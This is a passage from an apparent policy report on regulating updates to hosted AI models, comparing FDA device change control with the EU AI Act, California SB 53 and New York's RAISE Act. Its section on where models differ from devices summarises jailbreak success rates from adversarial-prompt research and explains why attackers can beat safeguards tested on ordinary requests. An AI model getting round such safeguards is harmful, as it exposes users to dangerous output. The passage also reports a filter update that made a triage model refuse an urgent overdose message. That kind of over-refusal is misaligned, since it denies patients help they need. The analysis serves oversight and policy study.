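| Pinned snapshot | The program calls a fixed version by name | Changes to filters, routing and inference software; retirement |
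| Regression suite | The maker reruns a fixed set of test cases and compares the results with earlier ones | Failures on messages unlike the test cases |
| Shadow running | A new version processes live messages next to the old one, but staff see only the old version's results | Rare failures, if the two versions overlap only briefly |
| Fallback | The program switches to another tested model, or shows nurses the messages unsorted | Faults that nobody has noticed |

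Innolitics, which sells engineering and regulatory services to device companies, asked the FDA in October 2024 whether rerunning a performance test every night would be enough to catch a cloud company changing a model without notice. Nightly tests would catch many such changes at low cost. But a generative model can answer the same question differently on two nights, so the device maker has to decide how large a difference should raise an alarm. If chance alone triggered the alarm on 5% of nights, the maker would investigate about 18 false alarms a year. A stricter threshold that gave a false alarm on one night in a thousand would cut this to about one every three years, but the test would miss more small declines. The altered model could also process up to a day's messages before the next test.

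Shadow running works better for a planned change of model, if the old version stays available long enough. Suppose the clinic program handles 2,000 messages a week and one in 200 describes an emergency. The maker could compare the two versions on about 260 emergencies in a six-month overlap, but only 20 in a two-week overlap. If the old model missed one emergency in 20 and the new one missed one in ten, the maker would expect one miss against two in the short test, a difference that could easily be luck. In the long test it would expect 13 against 26, which is much less likely to be luck. A maker can supplement a short overlap with emergency messages collected in advance, but these do not show how well the new model handles messages from current patients.

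The maker also has to prepare a fallback in advance. A second model inside the product is in effect a second version of the device, and the maker has to test it as carefully as the first. Showing nurses an unsorted list is simpler, but a product that patients use alone at home may have no clinician to take over.

A maker could also avoid the provider by running a model with openly published weights on its own machines, if it can fix the model's faults itself.

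### What a contract can add

Many of these defences work only if the maker learns of a change early enough. *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), from the health care law firm Hall Render, advises companies to review their contracts for versioning, notice of updates, audit rights, incident response and plans for losing the service. Innolitics similarly advises makers to negotiate fixed versions and change notices now.

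A notice clause limited to new weights would not have helped the clinic program's maker, because the provider changed a filter. The clause would need to cover filters, routing and inference software as well. The maker would also want a dated change log, so that if nurses noticed more missed emergencies in March, it could check what the provider had changed in February.

A signed contract with the model provider gives the device maker only limited protection. OpenAI keeps the right to retire models early, and other providers have good reason to want the same right. A provider that breaks its promise may owe the maker money, but that does not restore the old model. The maker also cannot transfer its FDA duties to the provider. A small device company may have to accept the provider's standard terms.

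### The FDA's discussion paper

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which it defines as models that imitate the structure of their input data to produce new content such as text or images (Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). The paper contains 26 questions for the public. The FDA's web page for *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no policy. It also leaves open whether the FDA could adopt the approaches in the paper under its existing legal powers.

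Binding rules could be a long way off. Final guidance on change plans came more than five years after the FDA's 2019 discussion paper. But the agency was authorising plans long before the guidance was final, and Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) cites this as an example of policy emerging from decisions on single products. A maker whose device depends on a hosted model may therefore learn from the next few clearances what the FDA expects.

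The agency would evaluate the finished device as users will encounter it, not just the underlying model. A maker would first run a large set of benchmark tests of the device's safety behaviour, clinical skill and reliability across patients and settings. It would then confirm the results under more realistic conditions, for instance by shadow running or asking clinicians to judge real cases. The benchmark tests would count excessive refusal as a failure, so rerunning them could catch the blocked overdose message if the test set included a similar message.

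These results would also serve as the baseline for later changes. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA distinguishes changes made by the device maker, the model's own continuing evolution, and updates by an outside model developer. The agency is considering a range of controls, from a record in the maker's quality system to FDA authorisation before the change goes into use. It asks which changes need only the lighter controls, and how makers should detect and evaluate changes to other companies' models.

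The maker of the clinic program might ask for a predetermined change control plan that lets it move to the provider's next snapshot if the new version passes the same tests. But that snapshot does not exist when the maker writes the plan, and the FDA's guidance asks for a limited number of specific changes. The agency accepts that makers may struggle to specify changes to generative AI fully in advance. It could still accept a plan that specifies the tests but not the new model, but it would then be relying on the tests to catch every important difference between the two models.

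Even a plan of this kind would cover only changes that the maker chooses to release. If the device calls the model through an alias that switches to each new version, the new model is in use before the maker has tested it, which defeats the purpose of setting acceptance criteria. A plan for a hosted model therefore makes sense only if the maker has pinned the device to a specific version.

### Less evidence before release

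The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty about a generative device's benefits and risks before release if the maker monitors it more closely afterwards. The maker could repeat the benchmark tests at intervals, have independent clinicians review a sample of real outputs, or watch for drift. The agency asks whether other AI systems could do some of this monitoring, and notes that somebody would have to evaluate those systems too.

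Innolitics strongly favours trading studies before release for monitoring afterwards. It argues that such a study measures one model version on one group of patients, months before launch, and that the cost can bankrupt a company before it sells anything. Monitoring can catch failures that no earlier study could have predicted. The consultancy has a commercial interest in cheaper submissions, but its argument about versions is a good one for hosted models, because hospitals learn little about a replacement model from a trial of a snapshot that the provider retires a few months after launch.

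However, Lenz, a device regulation specialist at a law firm, thinks the FDA may need new legal powers for its monitoring ideas, while its ideas for review before release seem to fit the existing process. The FDA would then be giving up evidence it can already demand in return for evidence it may be unable to require. Industry may also resist monitoring, as AdvaMed did when the FDA asked about it in 2025. Lenz adds that the FDA has previously offered, in its guidance on weighing benefits and risks, to accept later data in place of earlier certainty, but that in her experience it has been reluctant to do so.

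Accepting weaker evidence before release in exchange for monitoring afterward also assumes that someone can act on what the monitoring finds. If a maker's own update makes a device worse, the maker can return to the previous version. If a provider's update is the cause and the provider has withdrawn the old model, the maker may only be able to add its own safeguards, switch to a fallback or stop selling the device. The FDA would have more reason to accept weaker evidence for a device with a working fallback, or with a guaranteed right to keep using the old version for some time.

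### How a master file would work

Device makers often cannot tell the FDA how a hosted model was built, because the provider keeps that information secret. The FDA asks whether providers could submit it in a Foundation Model Device Master File, under its existing programme for confidential information. Brigid DeCoursey Bondoc, a lawyer quoted in Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA's approach to generative AI* (2026), compares this to how the agency handles drugs. A manufacturer of gel capsules may not want to tell the drug company what they contain, but the FDA needs to know in order to assess a drug that uses them.

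The provider would send the file directly to the FDA and give a device maker permission to refer to it. The maker would cite the file in its marketing submission, and the reviewers could read it alongside the maker's own tests. Neither the maker nor the public would see the contents. If twenty makers built devices on the same model, the provider would have to describe the model only once.

The file could cover the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, the uses the provider supports, and known limitations and failures. It could also include health care benchmark results, including results for different groups of patients, and details of the filters and any audit logs the provider keeps. The FDA's list also includes "update notification commitments", which are promises to tell others when the model changes.

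Filing would not authorise the model for any medical use, because the FDA regulates devices by their intended use. The same model could rank messages in one product and suggest insulin doses in another, with different instructions, documents, users and risks. A good score on a medical exam would not show that either product was safe. Each maker would still have to prove that its own device works, and having a file would not entitle a provider to advertise its model as cleared.

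The file could, however, make the maker's tests more useful. If a reviewer knew from the file that a model often misread doses written in an unusual format, they could ask the maker of the insulin product to test for that. But the maker could not prepare for the question, since it cannot read the file. Providers could solve this by giving makers a less sensitive version of the same information, perhaps in the documents they already publish with their models.

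### What the comments asked for

*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the comment period closed on October 19, 2026, and that patients, health care organisations, device companies and others responded.

Business groups mostly wanted the FDA to avoid new categories. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) is the closest to a model provider's view, because it draws on feedback from foundation model providers as well as device makers and health systems. The Chamber supports the FDA's idea of judging risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. But it warns that sharp lines between risk levels would lead makers to design around the lines instead of the risks, and it wants the FDA to write clear criteria with worked examples.

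The Chamber also objects to the FDA's comparison with how medicine assesses doctors. It wants tests of the specific tasks a device performs, since a test of general "competency" could imply that the product has human-like abilities. Task-specific tests would also help when the underlying model changes. A maker can rerun, on a new snapshot, a test of how the device handles urgent messages and get a clear result, whereas in a broad score, gains on some tasks may offset a loss on another.

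Health care groups were more concerned with responsibility. They asked the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, arguing that the companies that make the tools are best able to evaluate them, according to Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*. This is a reasonable demand from doctors who cannot inspect the device or the model. It is harder to apply when two companies made the product, because the device maker knows the medical task and the model provider knows what it changed in the model. The American Medical Association (AMA) called for oversight in proportion to risk.

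The Coalition for Health AI, a nonprofit that brings together health systems, researchers and technology companies, urged the FDA to keep rigorous review before release and strengthen surveillance afterwards, according to the headline on its letter at Targeted News Service. The coalition thus appears to reject the trade that Innolitics wants. Lenz raises a more basic objection, that the FDA's paper does not explain how makers should write the design requirements from which acceptance criteria come. Without those requirements, a maker could rerun its tests after every provider update and still not know what result would be bad enough to stop the product.

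### A master file without a promise of notice

The FDA acknowledges that providers have "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make a voluntary file useful. Innolitics thinks providers could use disclosure to attract device makers as customers. Some probably would, particularly those that already sell to hospitals. But a provider might be willing to describe its model and still decline to promise notice of changes, because the description requires some paperwork while the promise would restrict its engineers every week.

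Such a file would be somewhat useful on the day of review, because it would cover the training data and known failures of the version that the maker tested. But after the provider's first unannounced change, part of the file would describe a model that patients no longer use, and the reviewers would have no way of knowing. If the FDA had asked the maker for less evidence because of the file, it might even be worse off than without one.

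If the model provider promised notice of updates but sent it only to the FDA, the device maker, which has to rerun the tests and warn hospitals, would not learn of the change. The agency might also receive one notice that affected twenty devices and lack the staff to examine them all. The provider should therefore notify every maker that has permission to cite its file and send the FDA a copy.

Providers have good reason not to promise advance notice of every change. If a provider discovers that attackers can make its model reveal private data, it has to act quickly, and an early announcement could help the attackers. But the provider can still tell device makers when it makes the change, which would let a maker run its regression suite and switch to a fallback the same day. Providers have no comparable reason to withhold advance notice of planned changes, such as releasing a new model or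 retiring an old one.

The FDA may have no power to order a provider to make these promises, but it has power over the device. It could reject a change plan for a device that runs on a hosted model unless the maker showed that its provider had committed, in a master file or a contract, to give notice. The file would stay voluntary, but providers that refused to commit would lose device makers as customers. Some providers might accept that loss, because medical devices are a small part of their business. Device makers that use them would then have to find another provider or run an open-weight model themselves.

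## How far do device rules fit a model with no fixed purpose?

The FDA can influence a general-purpose model only through the medical devices built on it, and most products built on these models are not medical devices. Several researchers and officials have therefore suggested using the FDA's methods to regulate AI in general. Their proposals matter for updates because a regulator can control changes only to something it has already examined.

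### The case for borrowing

People who want an "FDA for AI" often have different parts of the agency in mind. The mildest proposal comes from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on telecommunications policy. Its *Food and Drug Regulation* (2024), part of a longer report on AI accountability, suggests that a notification like the 510(k) could suit AI systems of limited risk, and calls the FDA's database of adverse events "exemplary". It also warns that notification could slow development and that a badly run database could attract too many reports. Most AI medical devices have no reports at all, which points to the opposite danger of underreporting.

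*Safe before sale* (2023), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, goes much further. Drawing on interviews with 20 experts, it compares general-purpose models with class III devices, the riskiest kind, and judges the models to be at least as complex, more novel and potentially as dangerous. Many companies build on the same few models, so one fault can spread to all their products, and recalling a model after release may be difficult. The institute concludes that a model should need a regulator's approval just before its wide release. Developers would have to prove that the model is safe, since they know most about it, and the regulator's power to stop the sale would give them a strong incentive to share evidence.

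The institute also applies this reasoning to updates. Developers would document planned and foreseeable changes and share them with the companies that build on their models, and a significant change could trigger an outside audit. The institute warns that companies may underreport changes to avoid costs, as has happened in aviation.

*Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), by the AI Now Institute, an American research group, looks mainly at drugs and takes no position on whether AI needs its own agency. It puts most weight on the FDA's control over entry to the market. Large technology companies can budget for fines, but a drug company cannot sell anything without approval. That control also produced knowledge, because companies had to study how their drugs worked before they could sell them. They also had to show that the drugs did some good, whereas AI policy has concentrated on harm and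 left the benefits largely unexamined.

The two institutes disagree about where to apply these lessons. AI Now thinks FDA methods suit finished applications better than the underlying models, because nobody can list in advance every harm that a model with unlimited uses might do. For the models, it would require documentation, including of the training data, and it suggests learning from financial regulation, which deals with risks that spread through a whole system. The Ada Lovelace Institute in effect replies that the danger may already have spread by the time an application exists. Each is right about some harms. A regulator can test an exam-marking program for unfair grades only once the program exists, but waiting for an application would be too late if the model itself can help somebody make a weapon.

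### The case against prior approval

The idea has gained prominent supporters since then. In October 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped found modern AI, called for an FDA-style approval system (Shibu, 2026, *He Helped Create Modern AI*). Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the administration was considering releasing advanced models only after they were "proven safe", like drugs, though the White House chief of staff softened his remark.

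Official policy has not gone nearly that far. An executive order of June 2026 asks developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release (Cameron, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026). Participation is voluntary, and officials cannot block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). In July the departing White House adviser on AI ruled out formal licensing (PYMNTS, *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'*, 2026).

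*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay in the newsletter Out of Control responding to Hassett, argues that delays in approval also kill people. The FDA approved propranolol, a heart drug, in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. The essay cites estimates of thousands of deaths a year from delays to such drugs. Officials get the blame when a drug does harm but seldom when a good drug arrives late, so they lean towards caution.

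According to the paper, AI models often last only 10 to 15 months. A review as long as the FDA's 180-day supplement would use up 40% to 60% of that time.

The argument that review causes harmful delays is stronger against reviewing new kinds of product than against reviewing updates. When the FDA delays a drug, some patients have no alternative. While a regulator examines a new AI model, people can keep using the old one, so they lose only the improvement. The improvement may be large, but a much more capable model also has more untested abilities. The argument applies fully to safety patches, because delaying them leaves a known fault in place.

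Opponents and supporters of approval rules agree that they favour large companies, which can afford lawyers and trials. Both also question whether such rules are constitutional in the United States. The newsletter argues that requiring permission to release a tool that generates speech could be an unlawful restraint on speech, and AI Now lists the question as unsettled.

A further objection is that nobody has defined "safe". In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (2026), Lorica asks who would set the criteria if developers had to evaluate their internal models before using them to build successors. He prefers to apply existing laws to AI in each industry. Another option is a body like FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that regulates US stockbrokers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) reported in July that the industry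 and the administration might soon agree on one. Such a body could probably hire experts faster than a government agency, but it would have more trouble staying independent of the companies it oversees.

### Where models differ from devices

A medical device's intended use helps determine its risk class, which patients it is tested on and which changes need permission. A general-purpose model has no fixed intended use. The FDA's software flowchart has manufacturers consider whether a change could significantly affect performance tied to the intended use. For a model that writes code, answers tax questions and summarises medical notes, the answer will usually be yes for some uses and no for others, so a provider could use the test to justify a submission for every update or for none.

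Regulators can sometimes control a technology that has many possible uses. The Ada Lovelace Institute gives the example of gene editing, where the FDA makes developers specify their intended uses and allows human trials in only a few cases. This works because patients receive gene-editing treatments through trials and doctors, whereas chatbot users choose the purpose themselves each time they type a question.

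Acceptance criteria depend on an agreed measure of success. For drugs, the FDA and the company settle on "end points" before a trial, such as whether a tumour shrinks. According to AI Now, makers of general-purpose AI are much less likely to make such specific, testable claims. A regulator could still forbid particular declines, for example by requiring that an updated model give wrong drug doses no more often than the old one. Weighing losses against gains is much harder. Suppose an update halves a model's harmful answers about self-harm but doubles its refusals of harmless questions from nurses. The FDA's comparison of benefits and risks gives no result until somebody decides how many refusals are acceptable for each harmful answer prevented.

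Device tests also assume that users want the right answer, while some users of general-purpose models are trying to make them misbehave. Suppose a provider strengthens its safeguards and tests them with 3,000 harmful requests, all of which the model refuses. The provider can then be 95% confident that fewer than about one in a thousand similar requests would succeed. That failure rate would be excellent for a program that reads X-rays, but an attacker can try a thousand different requests. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of working, there is a 63% chance that at least one will, and the attacker can then share it with others.

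Attackers also look for requests that ordinary tests don't include. The Ada Lovelace Institute cites a 2023 experiment by Zou and colleagues, whose constructed prompts succeeded against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 up to 84% of the time. The prompts succeeded against Anthropic's Claude only 2.1% of the time, but they still produced behaviour that the model otherwise never showed, so a test made up of ordinary harmful requests would have missed it.

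Device makers assess the risks of a change before making it. This works less well for general-purpose models, because new abilities can appear during training or be discovered after release. In an FDA example, retraining gives an intensive-care monitor a new ability, and the maker can keep it out of the product until the agency has reviewed it. Users of a general-purpose model can find a new ability by asking for it, perhaps before the provider knows it exists.

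Frequent updates are a problem mainly for case-by-case review. At the seven-week pace of OpenAI's "chat-latest", if each version needed a 180-day review, three newer ones would be waiting when the regulator approved the first. Changes to filters and system prompts can come even more often. A predetermined change control plan would work better, but the specific changes and numerical criteria it requires are difficult to write for a model without a defined purpose.

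Finally, device rules rely on an experienced regulator. The FDA had about 18,000 employees in 2022 and has reviewed products for generations, so its staff can compare a new device with many older ones and inspect the factory. AI Now contrasts the FDA's budget, $7.2 billion in 2024, with that of the Federal Trade Commission, which has done much of the enforcement on AI and had $430 million in 2023.

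The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, is part of the Commerce Department. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. The administration finished its voluntary testing framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders cannot tell what counts as a good result.

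The Ada Lovelace Institute would deal with the regulator's inexperience by starting with light approval requirements and strict disclosure rules, then tightening the approval requirements as the regulator learned. This is sensible, but in the early years developers would have to prove safety before the regulator had decided what evidence to accept.

### What hosting makes easier

Some of the differences make faults easier to fix. A company that hosts its own model can replace it for every customer at once, whereas Tandem had to ask the users of its insulin pump app to install each fix. The company can also return to the old version immediately if it has kept that version running. Doing so cannot undo harm that has already happened, and it may bring back a fault that the update had fixed.

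The provider of an AI model handles the requests and answers itself. If it keeps logs, it can check across all its customers for a sudden rise in refusals, crashes or dangerous instructions, whereas device makers often have to wait for complaints. Logs are less useful for finding wrong answers, because they rarely contain the correct answer to compare against. For example, an inaccurate summary of a contract looks much like an accurate one. Privacy commitments may also limit what a provider can keep or read.

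The third advantage is that a provider can run the old and new versions on the same requests. Suppose the old version fails on 1.0% of requests and the new one on 1.2%. If the provider tested each version on a separate set of requests, it would need about 43,000 per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If it used one set for both, it could count the requests on which only one version fails. Suppose only the new version fails on 0.4% of requests, and only the old one fails on another 0.2%. About 12,000 requests would then be enough.

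Device makers can do this too. Fibresolve's maker did, but its scans were several years old, whereas an AI provider could use last week's requests. The method works best for single questions, because in a long conversation the two versions soon give different answers, and the user's next message may make sense only as a reply to one of them.

These advantages disappear when a company publishes its model's weights. It cannot recall the copies or see how people use them.

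### Weaknesses in the precedent

The FDA's record with AI is weaker than the proposals suggest. The Ada Lovelace Institute describes the demanding review of class III devices, but notes that only about 2% of medical software falls into that class. Nearly all AI devices have gone through the 510(k) route instead, so there is little evidence about how well strict FDA review works for AI.

Kim reports that clearances of AI devices rose from 18 in 2016 to 235 in 2024, while the total number of new devices barely changed. He considers proof by similarity fundamentally unsuited to machine learning. The Ada Lovelace Institute describes a related problem, "predicate creep", in which each device resembles the one before but the latest differs greatly from the original. If a regulator cleared each AI model because it resembled its predecessor, a developer could exploit the same weakness, reaching a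 very capable model through a series of modest steps without anyone having examined its abilities as a whole. The FDA requires companies to compare changes with the last cleared version, which prevents this only until the next clearance resets the comparison.

Kim also criticises the FDA for gradually moving from testing before sale to monitoring afterwards. In 2015 the agency wrote that controls after sale could, where appropriate, reduce the data it needed before sale, and Kim doubts that its monitoring is good enough for that. AI Now finds that the FDA's power drops sharply once a product is on the market. Change control partly makes up for this, because a company that needs a new 510(k) for an update must ask permission again. That may be the most useful part of the device system for AI, because so much changes after release.

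Even within medicine, experts disagree about whether device rules suit AI. In 1986 Vincent Brannigan, a professor at the University of Maryland, told a congressional committee that FDA staff seemed to think of software as "some kind of new bedpan". Kim, who quotes him, suggests regulating medical AI as a drug or creating a separate FDA centre for it. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA head, wants Congress to write separate rules for AI models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* (2026).

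Another difficulty is funding, since company fees pay for about half of the FDA's budget. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends mandatory fees for an AI regulator too, because a well-funded agency needs less help from the industry. AI Now warns that fees can instead make an agency more dependent on the industry, since the FDA must regularly account for its budget to the companies that pay them. The effect may depend on who sets the terms, as a levy fixed by law would give companies less influence than one they help to negotiate.

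Regulators that rely on outside experts also risk conflicts of interest. About a quarter of FDA advisory committee members had such conflicts over a five-year period, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute. An AI regulator would probably have even more trouble finding independent experts, because a few companies employ so many of the people who understand the most advanced models.

### Substitutes for intended use

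General-purpose models have no fixed purpose, so a regulator would need something else to measure updates against. One option is for providers to declare which uses they support and test each update on those. Starting to offer a model for a new use, such as teaching children, would then count as a major change even if the model stayed the same. But a provider could declare very few uses and disclaim the rest. The Ada Lovelace Institute mentions a proposal from Stanford researchers that would help by requiring companies to disclose how people actually use their models, for instance for medical advice or legal documents.

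Other proposals set limits on particular hazards. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that US agencies define hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with required safeguards for each level. The levels are modeled on the government's existing classifications of nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. An update would matter if it moved a model to a higher level or weakened a required safeguard. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act* (2026), a proposed bill, would require independent testing before companies use or deploy such systems and would ban the most dangerous ones.

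Anthropic has drafted a much narrower bill. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that the bill would block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Neely's *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department would have to ask a judge to stop the release. This is nearly the reverse of the FDA's approach, which requires a company to go to the government before it can sell. Neely welcomes a test that a court could enforce, but points out that a company tends to propose a limit it can meet. The full draft is unpublished, and the bill's effect would depend heavily on how it defines "imminent" risk.

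A third option is a capability threshold, which applies stricter rules to models that can do certain things. In 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed licensing AI work above a certain scale of capabilities, with tests such as whether a model can copy itself. A US executive order from the same period used a simpler measure, the amount of computation in training, and set the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. AI Now objects that this excluded every model then in use and ignored how people used the models. Training computation is also a poor measure for updates, because a new filter, a new tool or a little more training can change a model's behaviour considerably.

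The table applies each approach to four hypothetical updates.

| Update | Declared uses | Hazard limits | Capability threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider relaxes its filter on biology questions | Missed, if it already supports biology | Caught | Missed, because the model has not changed |
| New weights are much better at finding security flaws in software | Missed, if it already supports programming | Caught | Caught |
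| New weights translate medicine labels less accurately | Caught, if it supports translation | Missed | Missed |
| The provider begins selling the same model as a tutor for children | Caught | Missed | Missed |

Hazard limits and declared uses complement each other well because hazard limits address severe harm and declared uses address ordinary quality. A capability threshold adds little to them for an individual update, but regulators could use one to decide which models need this kind of control. Even together, these rules would miss a model that became worse at a task its provider had never promised to support. The provider might find the decline in its logs, but users who relied on the model for that task would often notice first.

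## What must AI developers do today when they change a model?

Neither the European Union nor the United States requires a developer to get permission before it changes a general-purpose AI model. The laws that apply require documents, usually by the day the changed model goes on sale. They mostly leave the developer to judge whether a change is big enough for these requirements to apply.

### High-risk systems in the EU

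The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for AI systems, meaning finished products, and for the general-purpose models inside them. Its rules for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, are the closest to device change control. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements on risk management, data, accuracy and human oversight. Makers of recruitment software do this assessment themselves, without a notified body.

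Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or changes the purpose for which it was assessed. An unplanned bug fix that affects neither is therefore not a substantial modification.

Article 43(4) also contains an exemption for systems that keep learning in use. A change does not count as substantial if the provider determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. Annex IV requires a detailed description of such changes and of the technical means of keeping the system compliant. This description resembles a predetermined change control plan, but the Act does not expressly require acceptance criteria or a comparison with the original version. For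 recruitment software, nobody outside the company has to review the plan. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, note that the EU exemption and the FDA's plans both presuppose evidence that an update changed behaviour only where the developer had declared it would. They knew of no method that produced such evidence for language models.

The exemption is little help to a company that builds on another company's hosted model, because it cannot describe the provider's later changes in advance. For example, if the provider points an alias to a newer model that ranks applicants less accurately, a recruitment firm using that alias probably needs a new assessment even though it has not changed its own product.

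The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for most high-risk duties. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to delay them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

The duties for general-purpose models took effect earlier, on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. Every provider must keep its technical documentation up to date and inform the companies that build on its model. Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, must also assess and reduce that risk.

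These duties do not depend on the term "substantial modification". In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission considers that a model begins with its large pre-training run, the initial training on a vast body of data, and that anything its provider does to it afterwards, before or after release, is part of the same model. On this view, a provider can retrain a model heavily for years without legally creating a new one, but the provider's duties continue throughout.

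A company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified version if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third as much computation as training the original. For a model trained with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold is about 6.7 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

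If the original model has systemic risk and a company does not know and cannot estimate that model's training computation, the company uses a threshold of a third of 10<sup>25</sup> instead. That is 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>, 20 times lower than in the example. A developer that keeps its training computation secret can therefore make its customers more likely to become providers.

The one-third test is useful because a company can apply it before starting work. But like other computation thresholds, it can miss small changes with large effects. Usama and Qadir cite earlier studies in which narrow fine-tuning, a small amount of extra training on one subject, eroded a model's safety training. A company that did this by accident would fall far below the threshold and have no obligations under the rules for models.

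### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories whose models have systemic risk send the Commission's AI Office a model report by the time of release, explaining why they consider the model's risks acceptable.

A signatory must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this explanation. The Code's examples include further training, access to new tools and more computation spent on each answer. If the signatory deliberately makes such a change, it must complete the new risk assessment and the updated report before the changed version goes on sale. It must also update the report for its most capable models at least every six months. Exceptions include models whose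 capabilities, behaviour and tools have not changed, and signatories due to release a more capable model within a month. Each update contains a change log with a version number, a date and the reasons for the revision.

This rule is the closest to the FDA's flowchart of all the current rules for general-purpose models. Both start from the risk a change could create, so a provider may have to update its report after adding a tool, even if the model's weights stay the same. But the provider decides whether its earlier explanation still holds. It must send the updated report to the AI Office within five business days of completing it, but it can release the model without waiting for a reply. The Code requires providers to publish only a summary, and only where that would help to assess or reduce systemic risk.

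### California, New York and Illinois

As of December 2026, California's SB 53 is the only one of three similar state laws in force. It was also the first of the three. Governor Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), and it took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The Illinois law, which the governor signed in July, takes effect the same day, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

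California's SB 53 contains the main rule, according to the unofficial copy in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys "a new frontier model or a substantially modified version". A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by rewarding successful answers). Deploying a model means making it available to somebody outside the company, unless this is mainly for development or evaluation.

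The report must include the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses, general restrictions on use, and a way for the public to contact the developer. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which the law calls large frontier developers, must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators took part. Catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The developer can put all this in a model card or system card, the technical description that accompanies a release.

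The law does not require developers to compare the new version with the old one, which the FDA's change plans do require. If an update made a model worse at translating medicine labels, the developer could publish a complete report without mentioning the decline.

SB 53 also does not define "substantially modified". Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk that explains how they determine when a model is "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". Frontier developers with lower revenue must also publish reports for substantially modified models, but they don't need a framework, so they don't have to explain how they decide which models qualify.

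A large developer must follow its own framework, including any test it has published there, but it can change the test. The law gives it 30 days to publish a material change to the framework and a justification, so it could adopt a looser test, release an update without a report and publish the new test afterwards. Having to justify the change publicly is some deterrent. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but this requirement does not cover "substantially modified".

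The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has a nearly identical rule, with the same trigger, report and developer-written test. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 didn't require the report, and lawmakers added it by amendment, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, including for failing to follow its own framework. These penalties don't apply to smaller frontier developers.

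New York's Department of Financial Services also has broad power to make rules under the Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It might use this power to set a common test for substantial modification, which neither legislature did. The firm also notes that companies that only build on other developers' models, including through APIs, are not frontier developers.

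Illinois uses the same trigger, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), but is the first state to require independent audits of large developers. An auditor who checks a company's compliance with its framework could also check how the company classified its updates, much as FDA inspectors do when they read letters to file. The audit would still come after the updates had been released.

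An older California law has a wider reach because it has no computation threshold. According to the bill digest on CalMatters, developers must document their training data before they release a generative AI system, or a substantial modification of one, to Californians. The law defines a substantial modification, which SB 53 does not, as an update that materially changes the system's functionality or performance, such as retraining or fine-tuning. However, the documentation covers only the training data, not safety results.

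### Federal proposals

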